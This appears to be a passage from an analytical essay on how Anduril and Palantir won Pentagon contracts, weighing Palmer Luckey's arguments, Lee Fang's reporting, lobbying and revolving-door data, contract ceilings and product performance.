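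He wants companies to develop products with their own money and then sell them to the Pentagon. In a later interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he gave the example of Fury, an uncrewed fighter jet on which Anduril spent $900 million of its own money. It flew 556 days after the company signed the contract. He also said Anduril makes about 40 per cent profit on its most mature products while charging a tenth of what its competitors do. If those figures are right, taxpayers gain even though the company's margin is much higher. He accepts that the model has limits, since no company could build a nuclear aircraft carrier in the hope of selling it.

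This is the strongest part of his case, and Palantir's lawsuit supports it. The Army had written its terms around a cost-plus development contract and shut out a company that offered a finished product. Horn's ruling shows that new suppliers faced a real obstacle and that connections were not their only reason for complaining about it, though it does not show that Palantir's software was better.

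Luckey also argues that rivals will build AI weapons whatever the United States does. He often quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. He says China can train its systems on surveillance data from more than a billion people. In his view, Americans would not accept such surveillance, so the United States should use its own advantages, including its military experience. When asked about a "digital Geneva Convention" at a conference in Lisbon, he said he had little confidence that it would stop Russia from building weapons that fire without human intervention.

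The argument works equally well for every country that fears its rivals, and it gives none of them a reason to stop, though he may well be right about Russia. Fang cited ethics experts who worried that hackers could take over autonomous weapons, or that a weapon could escalate a conflict by mistaking an incident for an attack, and being ahead of China would not remove either danger.

Fang also treated Luckey's views on ethics unfairly. He wrote that Luckey thought the United States should be trusted to use AI "without any ethical constraints". But in the Defense & Aerospace Report interview, which Fang used elsewhere in the story, Luckey said that the country needed to "set the norms about ethical use of autonomous systems" and that a human must always be responsible. The story should have reported this constraint, although it is weaker than it may sound. Luckey insisted only that a person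 answer for what the machine does, not that a person make every decision.

The third part of the case concerns companies that refuse military work. Luckey told Michigan Public (2024) that the big defense contractors lacked the talent for AI, while Google, Facebook and Apple had it and "were refusing to work" with the national security community. He argues that this leaves democracies weaker than governments that face no such refusals. He also thinks multinational companies with business in China have "hundreds of billions of reasons" not to put the American military first. In his view, the side with the better technology gets to set the ethical standards, so engineers who stay out of military work make abuses more likely.

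Anduril's sales policy is harder to reconcile with the defense of democracy. The company said in 2019 that it would sell to American allies but not to Russia or China. It did not answer when The Intercept asked whether those allies included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The claim that Silicon Valley refused military work was also exaggerated, even in 2018, when Microsoft was preparing a $480 million Army contract for augmented reality headsets. Luckey's interviewer mentioned Shah's view that Google's exit from Maven was one case and that much of the industry was "very, very engaged".

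### What the timeline can establish

Putting the events in order helps to rule out some explanations of how Anduril won its Maven contract.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2016 | A judge rules for Palantir against the Army |
| Late November 2016 | Trump appoints Stephens to the Pentagon transition |
| Late 2016 | Luckey calls Stephens about starting a defense company |
| January 2017 | Trump's inauguration, to which Luckey gave $100,000 |
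| 2017 | Luckey, Stephens and others found Anduril |
| May 2018 | Anduril hires Steckman |
| June 2018 | Google says it will not renew its Maven contract |
| About August 2018 | Anduril begins work on Maven; the Post column appears |
| November 2018 | Anduril announces that it has hired Brose |
| January 2019 | Anduril joins a group that helps contractors bid for military work |

Anduril was already working on Maven when it announced Brose's appointment, so his work for the company is unlikely to explain that contract. The bidding group, the National Armaments Consortium, is also unlikely to explain it. Brose and the consortium may have helped with later contracts.

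Stephens's time on the transition team, Luckey's inauguration gift, the lobbying that began in 2017 and Steckman's appointment all came earlier, and any of them could have helped, but so could other factors. Google had announced its departure two months before, and the Pentagon had reason to look for AI companies whose staff would not object. Anduril had tested Lattice on the border. Several of its executives came from Palantir and already knew how to sell software to the military. The dates fit all of these explanations, and more than one may be true.

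Critics had found a similar gap in Fang's work before. In October 2010 he wrote for ThinkProgress that the Chamber of Commerce put dues from foreign companies into the account that paid for its political ads, and that it was "likely skirting" election law. Leading Democrats went further and claimed that foreign money was paying for the ads. Jackson (2010) of FactCheck.org found in *Foreign Money?* that nobody had produced evidence of this, even after ThinkProgress defended the story in *Chamber's Latest Lie* by listing more than 80 foreign companies that had paid at least $885,000.

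Fang's Anduril story was careful not to claim that donations or lobbying had won the company the Maven contract. It reported the contract alongside the donations, lobbying and hires, and left readers to draw the connection. To prove one, a reporter would need the competing bids, the officials' evaluations of them and any messages between those officials and Anduril's political contacts. Palantir's lawsuit made similar documents public, and they showed Army officials keeping Palantir out despite its connections.

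## What later reporting by Fang and others adds

Fang's stories covered a few companies and well-connected people, so they could not show whether Anduril hired more former officials than other contractors, or whether its lobbying was unusually heavy. Since he left The Intercept in 2023, watchdog groups and other reporters have examined years of lobbying filings, career histories and contract data. The hiring and lobbying he described have clearly continued and grown, but it is harder to say whether they explain the contracts.

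### Moves between the companies and the government

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, traced people whom Palantir had hired from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress in *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation*, published in February 2025. They included Matthew Turpin, who had been China director on Trump's first National Security Council, and Wendy Anderson, who had been deputy chief of staff to Chuck Hagel, one of Obama's defense secretaries. Palantir had hired from both administrations, so it was evidently not relying on Thiel's friendship with Trump alone.

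The group also found six people who had moved between Palantir and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or jobs close to it, three in each direction. The office oversees the Pentagon's adoption of AI, so it matters a great deal to Palantir's sales. One of the six, Will Thibeau, replied that he had worked there as a contractor, not an employee.

The Intercept's 2019 story covered Anduril's work on Project Maven, whose deputy chief, Joseph Larson, later took a job at Anduril. Larson had worked on AI policy at Palantir for four years before he joined the Pentagon in October 2016. Anduril won its Maven contract while he was there. Two months after he left in 2019, a press report revealed that Palantir had one too. After his first job at Anduril, Larson went back to the Pentagon to run Maven, then returned to Anduril as a senior vice president in March 2024.

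A deputy chief of Maven was much better placed to influence a Maven contract than a lobbyist or a member of a transition team. But the Tech Transparency Project did not report that Larson helped choose either company, and he had not yet worked for Anduril when it won the contract. He did not respond to the group's questions. Even if he did nothing wrong, officials who may one day want a job with a supplier have a reason to favor it.

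The group gave no total for Palantir's hires and did not run the same search on any other contractor, so its findings cannot show that Palantir hires more officials than its competitors. Some of this movement is hard to avoid, because few people understand both military data and commercial software. Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment.

Toh and Ayoub list eight second-term Trump appointees from defense technology companies and the firms that invest in them. Michael Obadal, a senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its acquisition strategy. About six months later, the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Obadal had said he would recuse himself from most matters affecting Anduril's finances and give up his remaining stock, which should have kept him out of the agreement. Still, his post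 gives him far more say over what the military buys than Trae Stephens had on the 2016 transition team.

The Army also made Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve in 2025, along with executives from three other technology companies. They advise the Army on AI strategy. The Army says they will have no role in its contracts with companies, but advice to use more AI could still help their employers.

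Not every appointee from the investment world has been friendly to the newcomers. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, used to run a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, cites someone who heard Feinberg wonder aloud whether Anduril was "a real company" or only made "toys".

### How much the companies spend on lobbying

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) covers nine AI companies that had each recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a sizable stake in a company that had. Their combined spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees gave about 60 per cent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

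These figures confirm that the industry now takes Washington seriously, but they cannot show that lobbying worked, because the Bulletin picked companies that had already succeeded. A proper test would also include companies that lobbied just as hard and got nothing. Part of the increase probably comes from new companies hiring their first lobbyists, since suppliers such as Anduril and Anthropic did not exist ten years ago. Donations may have risen partly because 2024 was a presidential election year.

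Palantir's annual lobbying bill was only a little above $1 million in 2016 but had reached nearly $5.8 million by 2024, according to the Tech Transparency Project. In the last quarter of 2023 it spent more than Northrop Grumman, one of the five largest defense contractors. For 2025, Toh and Ayoub estimate $4.4 million, while NOTUS, a Washington news site, gives more than $6 million. Palantir (2025) reported expenses of $1.23 million in a filing that October, and four quarters at that rate would total a little under $5 million. The higher estimate may include payments to outside firms that the lower one leaves out. By either estimate, Palantir spent at least twice as much in 2025 as in 2020.

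The older contractors still spend more on lobbying. In 2025, Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX, formerly Raytheon, spent $10.6 million, while Anduril spent $1.7 million. Lobbying spending alone therefore doesn't explain Palantir and Anduril's growing success in winning contracts.

The comparison changes when lobbying is measured against defense revenue. By Toh and Ayoub's figures, Palantir spent about $4.90 on lobbying for every $1,000 of defense revenue in 2025, Anduril about $1.90 and Lockheed about 15 cents. One would expect higher ratios at companies whose investors are betting on future sales, though Palantir also lobbies on matters unrelated to defense. Anduril may also be copying the older companies' practice of spreading factories across many congressional districts, which gives members of Congress a reason to protect their programmes. It has opened plants in Mississippi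 and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island.

### Palantir's Democratic lobbyists

The 2016 and 2019 stories dealt mainly with people who had supported Trump. Palantir's work for the immigration authorities had made it unpopular with Democrats, and in 2026 it sought help from two lobbyists with long Democratic careers, Cristina Antelo and Debra Dixon. Antelo told NOTUS that the usual account of Palantir in Washington was "not accurate" and that she wanted to give Democrats more information. In June, *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the company had also hired a former Democratic senator and the former chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. The Revolving Door Project, another watchdog group, counted thirteen outside firms lobbying for Palantir in the first half of the year, at a cost of more than $2 million.

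Invariant, one of Palantir's outside lobbying firms, was already working for Anduril in 2018. Sludge's *DCCC Rakes in Millions from Palantir Lobbyists* (2026) reports that Invariant's lobbyists raised money for the House Democrats' campaign committee by "bundling", or collecting donations from clients and contacts and delivering them together. A bundler can bring in far more than one person may legally give, and often gets access to senior politicians in return. The money may not have come from Palantir, although the headline suggests it did, because Invariant also works for SpaceX and several cryptocurrency companies, and any of its contacts could have contributed.

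Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, backed Kamala Harris in 2024, then praised Trump's cost-cutting campaign after the election. This and the new hires suggest that Palantir wants access to whoever holds power, as most large contractors do, so Thiel's tie to Trump looks less important than it did in 2016. Palantir's reputation among Democrats was still poor enough for a campaign group to use it against a candidate. Leading the Future, a pro-AI group that has taken money from a Palantir co-founder, ran advertisements against a Democratic congressional candidate in New York that brought up his old job at Palantir.

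### Advisers and the rules for buying

In March 2024, a year after Fang left, The Intercept published *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War*, a story about Jacob Helberg, who was then advising Karp at Palantir. Helberg also sat on the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on threats from China. He was campaigning against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and said he had spoken to more than 100 members of Congress about it. The story argued that Palantir would profit if relations with China got worse.

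Experts told The Intercept they saw no legal conflict barring Helberg from the commission. But Bill Hartung, who studies the defense industry at the Quincy Institute, called his dual role "a clear conflict-of-interest". Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted Helberg to make clear whether he was speaking for Palantir or for Congress. Helberg's biography on the commission's website began with his Palantir job, but nobody mentioned the company at a February hearing where he attacked TikTok. Neither Palantir nor the commission responded to The Intercept.

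The conflict of interest was real, but the promised "windfall" was speculative. Banning a video app would benefit Palantir only if the ban worsened relations with China, this led to higher military spending, and some of that money went to Palantir. Helberg could also have believed what he said, as many people with no stake in the company did. He later became the State Department's undersecretary for economic growth, an influential job that doesn't involve buying military software.

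The Pentagon's own advisory boards have more direct financial ties to the industry. The 15 people appointed to its Defense Policy Board in summer 2026 include Theo Wold of Palantir, Thiel's associate Blake Masters and the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has a stake in Anduril, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and to Toh and Ayoub.

The industry has also got much of what it wanted in the Pentagon's purchasing rules. "Other transaction" agreements let the Pentagon buy without following most of the standard contracting regulations, including the law that requires competition. Since 2016, Congress has allowed it to move a successful prototype developed under such an agreement straight into production. The number of agreements rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Eric Schmidt recommended them in 2019 as chairman of the Defense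 Innovation Board, and Sankar asked the Senate for more of them in 2023. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software.

The fact that a company asked for a policy and got it does not prove that the company influenced the decision, because many officials wanted the same thing. In September 2001, before Palantir or Anduril existed, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was already complaining that the Pentagon's rules drove companies away. The number of agreements had also multiplied under both parties before Hegseth acted.

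These agreements also make influence harder to detect. Frank Kendall, who oversaw Pentagon purchasing under Obama and encouraged using the agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they carried a "risk of corruption". The Pentagon sends Congress an annual list of the agreements but does not publish it. It is unclear how far a losing company can challenge one in court. Much of what outsiders know about Palantir's 2016 dispute with the Army came from such a lawsuit.

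An official investigation could fill some of the gap, since the Pentagon's inspector general can read files that reporters cannot. *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, requested an investigation in August, citing reports that businesses affiliated with Trump were winning huge contracts.

### What the contracts are worth

Toh and Ayoub took the 100 contractors with the most defense revenue in 2025 and used procurement data to work out how much each one's defense revenue had grown in a typical year since 2016. Anduril came first at 143 per cent. Palantir came fifth at 54 per cent, behind the German weapons maker Diehl and two construction companies.

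Small companies can double their sales more easily than large ones, so the researchers also compared each company with the 20 contractors nearest to it in revenue in the year it first passed $10 million. By 2025 Palantir had grown about sixtyfold from $15 million in 2011, and Anduril more than thirtyfold from $27 million in 2019. Both grew much faster than their comparison groups. This is good evidence that their growth was exceptional, but it does not show why they grew so fast. The data also leave out classified contracts, and records of sales through resellers do not always include the name of the company that made the product.

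The headline contract figures are much larger than the companies' yearly revenues because they are ceilings on spending. In March 2026 the Army combined between 120 and 130 existing Anduril orders into one agreement worth up to $20 billion over five to ten years. The first new order under it was for $87 million, and the Army has no obligation to spend the rest (Mathews 2026, *A turning point at the Pentagon*). Palantir's 2025 Army agreement works the same way. Toh and Ayoub's contract list, published in March 2026, gives the sums the government had committed under Palantir's agreement and several others. Committed money is not the same as money paid, but it is a much better guide to actual spending than the ceiling.

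| Contract | Start | Committed | Ceiling | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir: Army-wide software agreement | July 2025 | $71 million | $10 billion | 0.7% |
| Palantir: Maven Smart System development | June 2024 | $293 million | $1.275 billion | 23% |
| Palantir: Army data platform (Vantage) | December 2019 | $550 million | $571 million | 96% |
| Anduril: Army augmented reality headset | April 2025 | $139 million | $22 billion | 0.6% |
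| Anduril: Navy counter-drone systems | March 2025 | $54.5 million | $2.5 billion | 2% |
| Anduril: special operations air defense | January 2022 | $906 million | $968 million | 94% |

The older contracts have nearly reached their ceilings, so a low percentage may only mean that an agreement is new. But a ceiling can be misleading, as the headset contract shows. Microsoft held it first, also with a $22 billion ceiling. By 2023 the Army had spent about $1.5 billion, and most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported physical discomfort or other impairments. The Army later handed the project to Anduril.

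The new Anduril agreement also avoids the cost-plus contracts that Palmer Luckey has argued against. Every order has a fixed price, so Anduril keeps the savings if it builds something cheaply and bears the loss if costs rise. Matthew Steckman, now the company's president and chief business officer, told Mathews that moving risk from government to industry was "the goal". Boeing lost more than $7 billion on a tanker aircraft that it had agreed to build on similar terms.

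Maven is now a program of record, so it no longer has to be funded as an experiment. That change may matter more to Palantir than any single contract ceiling. Planned spending on the Maven Smart System through 2029 is nearly three times what the Pentagon first budgeted in 2024, and by March 2026 the system was in use across the department.

### Other reasons the companies grew

War created much of the demand. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian forces held off a larger army partly with cheap drones, and the Pentagon began to invest heavily in drones and counter-drone systems, both of which Anduril already sold. In 2026 the military used Maven, which was connected to Anthropic's Claude model, to help coordinate thousands of air strikes on Iran, according to NOTUS.

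The dates limit how much either war can explain. Military AI contracts were already growing quickly from 2020. The war with Iran began in late February 2026, well after Palantir's Army agreement and only about two weeks before Anduril's. The two sides must have been negotiating Anduril's agreement for longer than two weeks. Demand explains why the Pentagon bought more drones and software, but not why it bought them from these two companies.

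Better products would explain that, but the evidence on performance is mixed. The Pentagon has kept ordering Anduril's air defense equipment and Palantir's data platform until the contracts were nearly full, which suggests that it is satisfied, or at least would find it hard to switch. Military leaders credit Maven with greatly shortening the time it takes to find and strike a target. But Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers.

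Anduril has had several public failures. Its drones crashed in Army and Air Force tests, and the Navy halted an exercise off California after struggling to control drone boats that used Lattice. Reuters reported that its drones had had "limited impact" in Ukraine. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, told Albergotti that established contractors were "gonna fight dirty" against a company that threatened them. Anduril says that failures in testing are part of how it develops products quickly, which is a reasonable explanation for the test failures but doesn't address the report about Ukraine.

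In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and other contractors had developed. The Army had taken on the system without being able to control what users saw or did on it, which left it open to spying by insiders, outside attacks and leaks. The Army says it "mitigated" the problems "immediately". The memo shows that officials were willing to criticise well-connected suppliers in writing, but the Army still signed the much larger agreement with Anduril six months later.

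Palantir has another advantage, separate from lobbying, because other companies build on its software. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on it for important components, and Anthropic has supplied its models to the military partly through Palantir's systems. Palantir can therefore profit from contracts that its competitors win, and the Pentagon would find Palantir harder to remove.

Parts of the Pentagon still exclude Palantir. In 2026 the company filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has spent eight years developing a system called MARS to replace a Cold War database. Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* reports that Palantir accused the agency of breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. Palantir won essentially the same complaint against the Army in 2016. The agency replied that MARS already consists mostly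 of commercial software.

A company that controlled Pentagon purchasing would not need to file such a protest. But while its complaint was pending, the company got unusual encouragement from a senior national security official in the Trump administration, who told Axios they "wouldn't be surprised" by "swift action" to give every company a fair chance, and that Hegseth himself could cancel MARS.
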